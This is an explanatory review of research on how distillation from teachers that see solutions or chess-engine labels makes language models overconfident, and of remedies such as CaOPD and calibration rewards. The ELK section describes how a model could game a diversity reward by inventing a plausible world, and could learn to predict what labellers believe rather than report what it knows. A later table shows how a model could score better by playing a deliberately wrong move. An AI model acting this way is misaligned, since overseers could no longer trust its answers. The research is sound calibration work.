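−(0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02) × log p − (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) × log(1 − p)

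= −0.692 × log p − 0.308 × log(1 − p)

As in the earlier forecast, the minimum is where p equals the first weight, so p = 0.692. This is the ordinary average of the teacher's two probabilities.

With reverse KL, the average loss is:

p × log p + (1 − p) × log(1 − p) − p × (0.7 × log 0.98 + 0.3 × log 0.02) − (1 − p) × (0.7 × log 0.02 + 0.3 × log 0.98)

Setting its slope to zero gives:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.7 × log(0.98 / 0.02) + 0.3 × log(0.02 / 0.98) = 0.4 × log 49 = 1.557

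p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.557)) = 0.826

So the student gives the move a probability of about 0.83, even though the hidden fact favours it only 70% of the time. *AVSD* (2026) derives both results in general form. Forward KL leads to the arithmetic mean of the teacher's distributions and reverse KL to their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

The surer the teacher, the larger the difference:

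| Teacher's two probabilities | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Reverse KL exaggerates an existing tendency, so if the hidden fact favoured the move exactly half the time, both losses would give 0.50. The direction of the exaggeration also depends on the teacher being equally sure when the move is good and when it is bad. A teacher that is much surer when the move is bad can pull the student's probability below the arithmetic mean.

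Some researchers see this sharpness as an advantage. *DemoPSD* (2026) combines the teacher and student distributions with a geometric mean because an arithmetic mean can spread probability over incompatible continuations. That is reasonable for producing a coherent solution, but a disadvantage when the probabilities should also express confidence. Comparing accuracy might not reveal the difference, since Sabbaghi and colleagues find that forward and reverse KL perform about equally well in practice.

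The difference between the two losses also explains an apparent disagreement between two papers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that a teacher with useful extra information is, on average, less uncertain than anyone who sees only the question. They conclude that distillation artificially sharpens the student's distribution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts from a similar inequality but concludes that the student's distribution can become less concentrated than the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues analyse reverse KL, while the other paper analyses forward KL. In the example with 0.98 and 0.02, both students are less certain than the teacher, but only the one trained with reverse KL is more confident than the evidence warrants.

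These calculations assume that training reaches the exact minimum, which real training does not. They also cover only the probability of a move or word. A forward-KL student gives "the attack wins by force" a probability of 0.69, but a reader sees only one sentence, not the probability, and that sentence is worded as confidently as the teacher's.

### Hints that always help

Zhang and colleagues have another explanation, which concerns how researchers choose the teacher's information. In the methods they study, the same model serves as teacher and student, but the teacher also sees a hint z, such as a worked solution. Their argument uses two success rates:

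- μ(x) is the chance that the student answers question x correctly without a hint.
- μ_T(x, z) is the chance of a correct answer given the hint as well.

Suppose the student solves 40% of a certain type of problem. Half of the available hints raise its chance to 70%, and the other half are misleading and lower it to 10%, so the average is still 40%. If the student learns to predict the teacher's chance of success under squared error, its best prediction is this average, which is perfectly calibrated.

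That is the first proposition in *The Illusion of Certainty*. The student can never reproduce the teacher's separate values of 70% and 10%, but the best prediction of them is its own success rate. The proof uses the law of total expectation:

average of μ_T(x, z) over all hints = μ(x)

This holds only if researchers don't select hints for being helpful. In practice they do, because they use correct solutions and successful attempts as hints. In the example, they would keep only the hints that lead to a 70% success rate. The best prediction of the teacher's success is then 70%, but the student alone still succeeds 40% of the time, so the student's target is 30 points too high.

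The general derivation is just as short. Assume that for every question, the selected hints on average leave the chance of success at least as high as before, and that for some questions they raise it:

average of μ_T(x, z) over selected hints − μ(x) ≥ 0 for every x, and > 0 for some x

The average over all questions is positive, and this average is the optimism in the target. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the hints help. Experiments are needed to show whether a student will actually adopt the inflated target.

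A teacher with the answer could avoid this optimism. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own solution, so it could compare that solution with the correct answer and assign a confidence of 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. Its average confidence would then equal the student's success rate. But Zhang and colleagues report that the teacher's confidence is concentrated near 100%. The worked example in its prompt also ends with a confidence close to 100%, which may lead the teacher to repeat that number instead of grading the student's work.

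*DAPD* (2026) attributes unsupported confidence mainly to the difference in information rather than to the teacher's quality alone, because the effect shrank when both sides of the comparison received the same information. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, a hint is also riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

Training sets for chess explanations involve similar selection. C1 learned from a writer that had every solution in advance, and QUEEN first trained only on texts whose moves had passed Stockfish's check. The student therefore learns the tone of analyses that turned out well and never sees how a writer should sound when the analysis might be wrong. ChessBench avoids this selection by scoring every legal move.

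### Reporting a judgement or predicting the engine

Suppose a student learns to answer "Is White winning?" from Stockfish's scores. It could report its own analysis or predict Stockfish's evaluation. If both methods give the same answer on every training position, we cannot tell from the labels which one the student uses.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) deals with a similar problem. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine, and the model may contain information about the tampering that the pictures do not. Developers would like to train the model to answer questions truthfully, using cases where people know the answer. But in all those cases, a model that reports the information it contains gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person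 would believe. Such training therefore doesn't favor the truth over what the questioner thinks is true, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains.

In the camera example, the model may know more than the people who label its answers. In chess, the labeller knows more than the student. The danger is therefore that the student displays knowledge it does not have, whereas the camera model might conceal knowledge that it does have. The labels are ambiguous in both cases, and where the two methods disagree, they favour the wrong one:

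| Position | The student's own analysis | Stockfish's label | Answer with the lower training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple win | Winning | Winning | Both are equal |
| A sacrifice too deep for the student | Unclear | Winning | Predicting Stockfish |
| A fortress that Stockfish misjudges | Draw | Winning | Predicting Stockfish |

In the last row, the student loses reward for being right. In the middle row, it also loses reward for answering "unclear", even though that answer accurately describes its own analysis. More labels of the same kind would not help, because predicting Stockfish perfectly would still give the lowest possible loss on all of them.

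Adding a penalty or bonus to the training loss may not help either. One proposal was to reward models whose answers vary more, on the theory that a model that merely predicts people's beliefs would give monotonous answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a model could earn this reward without reporting anything it knows. The model can use its internal state as a source of random numbers, pick a possible world that fits what a person can see, and answer as if that world were real. The model in Gao's argument does the same thing when it guesses the missing facts and then writes as if it had seen them.

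Researchers need evidence from outside the engine's labels to tell the two methods apart. For example, they can have the student play White in positions it evaluates as winning for White. The results show whether its confidence matches its own ability.

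## What do experiments show about confidence after such training?

No published study appears to have measured calibration in a language model trained on engine output. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics, where models that learned from a better-informed teacher expressed much less doubt and often gave more wrong answers. These experiments count correct answers and words that express doubt, but do not measure the models' stated confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* does, and the next section covers its results and the proposed remedies.

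### The closest results from chess

Bhaskar and colleagues tested QUEEN's moves, variations and prose, but not the calibration of the verdict that ends each explanation. In one sample, Black promotes a pawn, loses the new queen and captures a rook, and QUEEN calls the position "Decisively winning for black by approximately 5.22 pawns". Calibration would be easy to test by comparing many such verdicts with Stockfish's evaluations, or with the results of games QUEEN plays from those positions.

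The prose test shows that fluent writing is a poor guide to the quality of the chess. GPT-5.6 Sol rated C1's fluency at 4.94 out of 5 and its own at 4.99, although only 38.8% of C1's moves in ordinary positions were free of serious mistakes. But fluency here means grammar, clarity and readability, so a hesitant text full of "perhaps" could score just as highly.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) measures confidence in a chess variant with hidden information. Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite expressed high confidence in 62 of the captures it made and was right about one of them. The samples for other models are much smaller, with 14 such captures for GPT-5 mini and eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study did not train any of these models on engine output, so a language model can be badly overconfident in a chess-like game without such training. Showing that engine training causes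 overconfidence would require comparing the same model before and after training. The result may also not carry over to ordinary chess, which has no hidden information.

### A model that knows the solution stops hesitating

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced how a loss of expressed doubt passes from teacher to student in mathematics. They started with 100 problems that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and had the model answer them again with different amounts of help. In each answer, they counted ten words that often signal doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

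| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

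The drop from 182.5 to 8.8 comes mostly from shorter answers. The last column, calculated from the two before it, falls by about two thirds.

Giving the model only the write-up raised accuracy from 30% to 78% but hardly reduced its expressions of doubt. Those stopped only when the model had a complete line of reasoning to follow. Stockfish's principal variation is more like the write-up, because it gives the moves without the search that rejected the alternatives. A writer given only those moves may therefore express more doubt than the last row suggests, unless the instructions discourage it.

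The confident tone in the last row is justified because the model is right 98% of the time. A model that cannot find the solution will be overconfident if it learns to write the same way.

### Training on answers without doubt

To test this, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on two sets of 800 correct answers, one it had written without help and one it had written with the full solution in view. They then gave both versions new problems from four mathematics tests, including two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students.

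| Test | Before training | After unguided answers | After guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of a few points means little, but the fall from 54.8% to 20.2% is about ten problems. The other three tests show similar drops. Every training answer was correct, so a filter like those used on chess explanations would have removed none of them.

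According to Kim and colleagues, the guided answers are short because their writer could see the solution, and a student model that imitates them loses the hesitation it needs to explore and correct mistakes. But the guided answers are about 2,000 tokens each, against 12,000 in the other training set, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone whether the student did worse because it lost this hesitation or because it learned to stop early.

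Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found a related problem with facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions and varied how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned unfamiliar answers more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more false statements about things it had known before. The usual explanation is that such training teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. An engine's label may act like an unfamiliar fact for a student model that cannot calculate far enough to derive it.

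### C1's training texts

C1 also learned from texts by Gemini 3 Flash, which had been given the answer. Tang and colleagues told Gemini to write as if it were discovering the answer, which could have kept some doubt in the texts, but they also asked for a few sentences in an objective voice, without phrases such as "I notice".

Responses shortened far more than in the mathematics experiment. Gemini used 6,418 tokens per puzzle when it worked alone, while C1 used 188 after fine-tuning on Gemini's texts, about one thirty-fourth as many. After reinforcement learning, C1's answers were still short, at 178 tokens. Tang and colleagues had kept a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, partly to keep the answers short.

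C1 still became much better at puzzles, which does not contradict the mathematics result. The mathematics model already solved half of the AIME problems by reasoning at length, so training could disrupt a method that worked, whereas C1's starting model could hardly solve a chess puzzle. We also can't tell from C1's higher accuracy whether its calibration improved or worsened. Counting the ten words of doubt in C1's training texts would at least show how much hesitation remained in them despite the instructions.

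### When the teacher scores the student's own attempts

Kim and colleagues found that a student trained by on-policy distillation can come to show less doubt, even though it does not copy the teacher's short answers. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that can see the solution.

Reinforcement learning slightly increased the seven-billion-parameter model's use of doubt words and raised its AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%. Self-distillation with the full solution reduced doubt and lowered that score by about 40%. When the teacher saw only the write-up, the student's score fell less but still ended below its starting level. This matches the earlier result that the write-up had little effect on the teacher's hesitation.

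Results were more mixed for Qwen3-8B, a model that can reason at length or answer more directly. With long reasoning switched on, both training methods shortened answers and reduced doubt. Reinforcement learning did this without much loss of accuracy, so some of the original hesitation was unnecessary. Self-distillation reduced length and doubt further, and accuracy fell below its starting level. With long reasoning switched off, reinforcement learning quickly increased both doubt and answer length, while self-distillation shortened answers and lowered the AIME 2024 score from 25% to 23%.

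The student became more overconfident when the teacher was updated during training than when the teacher stayed fixed. The updated teacher was a slowly changing copy of the student, so it became more confident as the student did, which in turn made the student even more confident.

The direction of the KL divergence does not explain these drops in accuracy. Kim and colleagues define their self-distillation loss with reverse KL, but in their experiments fine-tuning, which amounts to minimizing forward KL, also caused a large drop in accuracy.

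### Do the words of doubt matter?

Kim and colleagues tested this by penalising the words directly. During reinforcement learning, they gave each of the ten words an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct answers, so training always made these words less probable. The model's answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. The model had no teacher with the solution in this experiment, so losing these words can lower accuracy by itself.

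However, the penalty may remove second calculations as well as expressions of doubt, because models often write "check" or "wait" before recalculating. The experiment therefore shows that these words help the model reason, but not that they indicate how likely its answer is to be right.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tried the opposite change. They took wrong solutions by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the text, and had the models continue. In some runs they first inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?", which does not identify the mistake. With this sentence, the models corrected about 15% of the wrong solutions. Without it, they corrected almost none when continuing from the 90% point. The experiment used only wrong solutions, so it does not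 show how many correct ones the same sentence would make wrong.

The same paper examined how often such doubts are justified. Reasoning models sometimes go back over a step without having found a mistake. Averaged over four models, only 24.4% of these corrections came in solutions that had gone wrong, as judged by GPT-5. For the model in the fine-tuning experiment, the figure was 37.3%.

Doubts that are usually mistaken can still help a model, because occasionally catching an error is worth several unnecessary checks. The number of doubt words is therefore a poor measure of calibration. A model may write "maybe" 180 times in an answer and still be overconfident in its conclusion, while a well-calibrated model may rarely use the word.

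### Where fewer doubts did no harm

In other subjects, self-distillation has both shortened answers and improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results for science questions, tool use and programming. In chemistry, the student model learned faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning and produced much shorter answers.

They think this is because the training and test problems were so similar. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. The programming set has 131 problems, all used in both training and testing, although the final test cases include some that the student's programs did not face in training. The mathematics experiments used about 14,000 varied problems and tested the student on different ones.

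To check this explanation, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on one, eight, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind reinforcement learning even on the training problems. It made the model worse on new problems in every case, most of all after training on the smallest sets. Hesitation seems to matter much more on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones, where it matters little.

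Chess puzzles are somewhere in between. They repeat a limited number of themes, and C1 did best on the puzzles that resembled its training data, but a chess game soon reaches positions that nobody has seen. A confident style that is harmless on familiar forks and pins could therefore cause problems in an ordinary middlegame.

### Could the student have worked it out?

Several papers published between August and November 2026 disagreed about what a student learns from a teacher that has the solution. The literature review *One Symptom, Three Levers* argues that a teacher's extra information helps a student that could reconstruct it and harms one that would have to guess or memorise it. The review takes this rule from robotics, where a teacher that sees the exact positions of all cars can train a driver that has only a camera, because the driver can reconstruct those positions from the picture.

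The review supports the rule with other researchers' experiments. In one, a stronger model taught a weaker one. The student scored 63.0 on a general exam when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had hints for each step without the calculations. In another, self-distillation worked better when the teacher saw a critique of the student's mistakes than when it saw the correct solution. The review also cites a study by Simran Kaur and colleagues in which self-distillation lowered accuracy by up to 17% in models that reason at length, although the same extra information helped models that don't.

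These results fit the rule, but the review notes that nobody has compared all the kinds of information under the same conditions. If the rule applies to chess, Stockfish's moves should help with a mate in two, which the student can work out, and may do harm when the proof is too long for the student to work out, but nobody has tested this.

In another experiment in the review, token probabilities alone would not have revealed this kind of damage. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt success rate from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve and lost some of its rarer solutions. Yet its next-token predictions were less certain than those of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

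### Does the solution have to be the right one?

If the teacher passes on knowledge from the solution it is given, that solution should need to match the problem. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this by giving the teacher the solution to a different problem. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores on four mathematics tests after training on mathematics problems, with the student's long reasoning switched off during testing.

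| Teacher | What the teacher saw | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6% |
| Answers directly | Correct solution | 59.5% |
| Answers directly | Solution to another problem | 67.6% |
| Reasons at length | Correct solution | 59.4% |
| Reasons at length | No solution | 60.3% |

The wrong solution worked better than the right one when the teacher answered directly. When the teacher reasoned at length, having no solution generally worked about as well as having the correct one. There were exceptions, as the correct solution helped two smaller models on some mathematics tests, while the smallest model did better in science without it. Shrestha and Tessier ran each version once, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation in training.

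### Moving away from the teacher

He, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*. They noticed that in a widely used form of self-distillation, the student becomes more accurate while its predictions move away from the teacher's. The cause is a safety limit in the loss. The loss sums q × log(q/p) over all possible next tokens, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's, and the limit caps each term at 0.0000001.

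Suppose the next word can only be "wait" or "so". The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the teacher, which has access to the solution, gives "wait" 20% and "so" 80%.

- "So" contributes 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.376. This is above the cap, so changing the probability of "so" slightly has no effect on its contribution.
- "Wait" contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = −0.183. This is below the cap, so it still counts, and it falls further as the student's probability for "wait" rises.

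The student can therefore reduce the loss only by outputting "wait" more often, although the teacher would output it less often. A proof by He and colleagues shows that this training step is equivalent to training toward a different target, which for "wait" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% here.

The researchers then compared moving students towards the teacher with moving them away. Without the cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved towards the teacher. Its answers shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. To move students away, the researchers used a target proportional to p²/q, or a milder version of it. In the example, p²/q is 1.25 for "wait" and 0.3125 for "so", and normalizing these values gives "wait" a target probability of 80%.

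| Model | AIME 2024 before training | With the capped loss | Moving away from the correct solution | Moving away from another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4% | 18.3% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 27.5% | 67.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 48.5% | 73.8% | 71.5% |

Moving away from an irrelevant solution worked almost as well as moving away from the correct one. He and colleagues conclude that such teachers are "thinking switches", which control how much a student reasons but do not teach it what to think. They argue that any solution makes the teacher less likely to write words such as "maybe" and "wait", so training in the opposite direction restores them.

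The table shows the best scores from single training runs. With the stronger version of the method, answers grew until they all hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to zero. The benefit also did not come from length alone. In another experiment, the teacher saw only a final answer that matched the student's. Training the student to move away from this teacher also made its answers several times longer, but the best score was only 16.3%.

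All three models can reason at length, but the researchers had switched this ability off, so the gains probably came from recovering something the models had already learned. Self-distillation also limits how much the teacher can teach, because the teacher and student are the same model. When He and colleagues used a stronger model as the teacher, the student's average over seven tests rose from 35.6% to 53.6%. When they also gave that teacher the solutions, the average was slightly lower, at 51.2%.

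### Evidence that the content matters

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that irrelevant solutions had a smaller but opposite effect. They used 5,319 mathematics problems, with each solution given in six forms, from the bare answer to the full reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B improved by 1.8 points without any solution and by 3.1 with a polished solution, the most useful form. Replacing the polished solution, or a list of its key steps, with one from another problem lowered accuracy by about two points. If solutions worked only as switches, it shouldn't have mattered which problem they came from.

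The difference from Shrestha and Tessier's result may come from the cap. In the experiment where the wrong solution won, Shrestha and Tessier used the same tiny cap as He and colleagues, so the student may have been moving away from the teacher. Their measurements partly support this. The correct solution had shifted the teacher's predictions in a certain direction, and at two of three model sizes the student's predictions moved against that direction or hardly along it. Zhang and colleagues used a cap of 0.05, which leaves more of the teacher's preferences intact. The two studies also differ in how the teacher reasons and how they test the student, and nobody has run an experiment that changes only the cap.

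Zhang and colleagues also cast doubt on the simple explanation that training harms the student by discouraging words of doubt. Their teachers made such words less probable whether the student wrote short, direct answers or long reasoning, yet training on short answers improved the student and training on long reasoning made it worse. When they removed or reduced the loss at words such as "wait" and "but", the student used them about as often as before and did not become more accurate. This suggests that protecting a few words is not enough to preserve the habit of checking. It does not refute the penalty experiment by Kim and colleagues, since punishing a word is different from no longer discouraging it.

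A thinking switch can explain only part of what happens in chess, because it applies to models that already know how to solve the problems but don't reason enough. C1's starting model couldn't already solve them, so training must have taught it something about chess. C1 learned its moves and its short, assured style from the same texts, and no experiment has separated the two.

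## How can the student's confidence be corrected, and at what cost?

Training students on their own success rates instead of the teacher's certainty has removed much of the overconfidence in their stated percentages, with little loss of accuracy in most tests. Researchers measured stated confidence on science questions, tool use, general knowledge and mathematics, and only the work on game results used chess. No published study appears to have tried these remedies on a language model trained on engine output.

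### Training the student on its own success rate

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues propose calibration-aware on-policy distillation, or CaOPD. The student still learns its answers from a teacher that can see a solution, but it learns its confidence from its own results. For a chess puzzle, the method would work as follows:

1. The student attempts the puzzle eight times without help. Three attempts end in the right move, so its success rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.
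2. The student writes another attempt, which ends with "Confidence: 0.95". The program changes this number to 0.375.
3. The teacher, a copy of the student, receives the puzzle and a worked solution that ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The program changes this number to 0.375 as well.
4. The student and the teacher each assign probabilities to the words of the edited attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

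During the analysis, the teacher still favours words that lead to the solution. When it reaches the confidence, it tends to repeat the 0.375 marked on the solution in its prompt. The program takes new samples as training continues, so if the student later solves the puzzle in six of eight attempts, the target rises to 0.75.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 37.5%, the standard error is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 8), or about 17 percentage points. These errors are random, so they largely cancel out over many similar puzzles. Smaller samples have a worse problem because they allow fewer target values. With one attempt, the target can only be 0% or 100%, so the training data contain no intermediate values. Zhang and colleagues tried between one and 32 attempts and found that the number hardly affected accuracy. Students remained overconfident with up to four attempts,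 but the gap between confidence and accuracy mostly closed at eight.

Each puzzle has a single target, so the three right attempts and the five wrong ones would all get 37.5%. This teaches the student how hard the puzzle is for it, but does not directly teach it to recognise which of its analyses went wrong.

The eight attempts require extra compute during training unless the distillation method already generates them. After training, the student outputs its confidence along with a single answer. The usual alternative is to sample several answers to every question and measure how often they agree, which multiplies the compute needed to use the model.

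### What the correction achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested two student models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. They added the correction to two existing self-distillation methods. In SDFT, the teacher receives a reference answer from the data set, while in SDPO it receives one of the student's successful attempts. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

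| Student, task and method | Accuracy, ordinary → corrected | Gap before training | Gap after ordinary distillation | Gap after CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science, SDFT | 49.1% → 50.0% | +58.7 | +48.1 | −11.8 |
| Qwen, science, SDPO | 80.6% → 80.3% | +58.7 | +12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen, tool use, SDFT | 67.6% → 70.6% | +32.4 | +32.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, tool use, SDPO | 66.2% → 70.9% | +32.4 | +31.1 | −5.7 |
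| Olmo, science, SDFT | 45.2% → 44.8% | +49.3 | +43.0 | +8.1 |
| Olmo, science, SDPO | 63.0% → 64.0% | +49.3 | +31.9 | +22.7 |
| Olmo, tool use, SDFT | 67.6% → 72.1% | +36.7 | +30.5 | +17.0 |
| Olmo, tool use, SDPO | 68.0% → 67.6% | +36.7 | +30.5 | +11.0 |

CaOPD brought the gap closer to zero in all eight cases and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points. It worked better for Qwen than for Olmo, which stayed overconfident throughout.

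In all eight cases in the table, ordinary distillation raised both stated confidence and accuracy, but it raised accuracy more. The gap between them therefore narrowed, although Zhang and colleagues write that it widened. On the science questions, SDFT raised Qwen's average confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. These students were already badly overconfident before distillation. The results fit the argument that a teacher with the solution pushes confidence towards 100%, but they do not show that distillation made the students more overconfident overall.

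The best figure in the table, −0.7 for Qwen on tool use, also looks better than it is, because answers with far too much confidence and answers with far too little cancelled out in the average. The student's average confidence was 69.9% and its accuracy 70.6%, but its expected calibration error was still 22.8 points, down from 32.1. The Brier score improved from 0.320 to 0.242, but a student that always gave 70.6% as its confidence would have scored better, at 0.208 (0.706 × 0.294).

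Chance may explain part of this. The SDFT accuracies for tool use are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests the test had only 68 questions. If so, the rise from 67.6% to 70.6% amounts to two more correct answers. All four corrected SDPO students had lower Brier scores than a constant forecast would have had, so their confidence carried some information about which answers were right. Only one of the four corrected SDFT students beat the constant forecast, and none of the eight students did after ordinary distillation.

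Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen on tool use, the rate was 8.5% with SDFT, because the student gave a confidence close to 100% almost every time, and 55.5% with CaOPD. Random confidences without ties would score 50%, but ties count against the student, which makes the SDFT score look worse.

The correction can go too far in small models. After CaOPD, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right about 58% of the time but stated an average confidence of roughly 30%. Zhang and colleagues present this as an honest reflection of the model's limits, but the model was underconfident by about 28 points.

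### Does the correction carry over to other tasks?

A chess student corrected on puzzles would also have to judge ordinary positions, so it matters whether the correction still works on a different task. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a general "meta-skill", but their results depend on which task the model is corrected on and which it is tested on.

| Qwen trained on → tested on | Accuracy | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
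|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use → science, ordinary | 36.7% | 96.1% | 59.9 points |
| Tool use → science, CaOPD | 44.3% | 33.4% | 35.8 points |
| Science → tool use, ordinary | 66.2% | 99.1% | 32.9 points |
| Science → tool use, CaOPD | 64.7% | 95.4% | 30.7 points |

The student trained on tool use was much less overconfident on science questions, though still poorly calibrated. The student trained on science questions was almost as overconfident on tool use as the untrained model. Further training on the new task helped. The corrected student trained on tool use and then on science had a calibration error of 12.6 points on science questions, compared with 51.3 for ordinary distillation.

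Some commercial models from early 2026 were well calibrated on the same chemistry questions without this method. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time with an average confidence of 83.8%. Its calibration error was 2.7 points, compared with 14.1 points for the most accurate of the corrected Qwen students. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.7% but an accuracy of 71.9%. Large models can evidently become well calibrated, but their developers have not disclosed how they train them.

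### Adding a penalty to the reward

Reinforcement learning can also teach a student to state its own success rate. Under the usual binary reward, a lucky guess earns as much as a solution the student is sure of. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With stated confidence q, the reward is:

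reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the student's answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is:

p − p × (1 − q)² − (1 − p) × q²

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2 × (p − q), so the best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p − p × (1 − p) = p². This is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the student can't raise its expected reward by choosing a worse answer to make its confidence easier to get right.

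That would be a danger with some other rewards. The table compares three strategies under three rewards, assuming the student's best move in a puzzle is right 37.5% of the time.

| Strategy | Brier penalty alone | Right answer plus Brier penalty | Right answer plus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move, 100% confidence | −0.625 | −0.250 | Minus infinity |
| Best move, 37.5% confidence | −0.234 | +0.141 | −0.287 |
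| Deliberately wrong move, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier penalty alone, the student scores best by playing a move that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. The same happens with the logarithmic penalty, even when right answers earn a point, because that penalty has no upper limit. Only the combination in the middle column gives the student its best score for trying to find the right move and reporting its confidence accurately.

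Damani and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the student had to detect when it lacked the information to answer.

The student wrote a short analysis of how sure it could be before giving a percentage. The analysis reduced calibration error, but the penalty in the reward reduced it far more. On HotpotQA, a student with the ordinary reward had an error of 37 points, which fell only to 34 when it was asked to write the same analysis. The student with the penalty had an error of 9 points without the analysis and 3 with it. The analysis lengthened answers to about 249 tokens, compared with 92 under the ordinary reward.

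The probabilities that the student assigned to the words of its answer were a poor substitute for asking it to state its confidence. Their calibration error on HotpotQA was 36 points, because the student had usually chosen an answer during its reasoning and then assigned that answer a probability near 1 when writing it out.

### How much accuracy does the penalty cost?

Two groups have measured the downside of RLCR, and their results disagree. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward, then the result for RLCR.

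| Test | Researchers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 |
| Mathematics | Damani and colleagues | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.5% → 65.8% | 17 → 14 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 65.7% → 61.9% | 30 → 18 |
| Science, Olmo | Zhang and colleagues | 59.7% → 53.4% | 35 → 23 |
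| Tool use, Olmo | Zhang and colleagues | 68.4% → 60.6% | 29 → 21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point in Damani and colleagues' study, but by 3.8 to 8.7 points when Zhang and colleagues applied it, and it also improved calibration less. They call the lost accuracy a "capability tax", but they were testing a rival to their own method, on different tasks and with models that had already learned to follow instructions. RLCR may have done worse because it needed different settings. Even in Zhang and colleagues' tests, its calibration error for Olmo on the science questions was slightly lower than that of CaOPD with SDPO, 22.9 points against 24.1.

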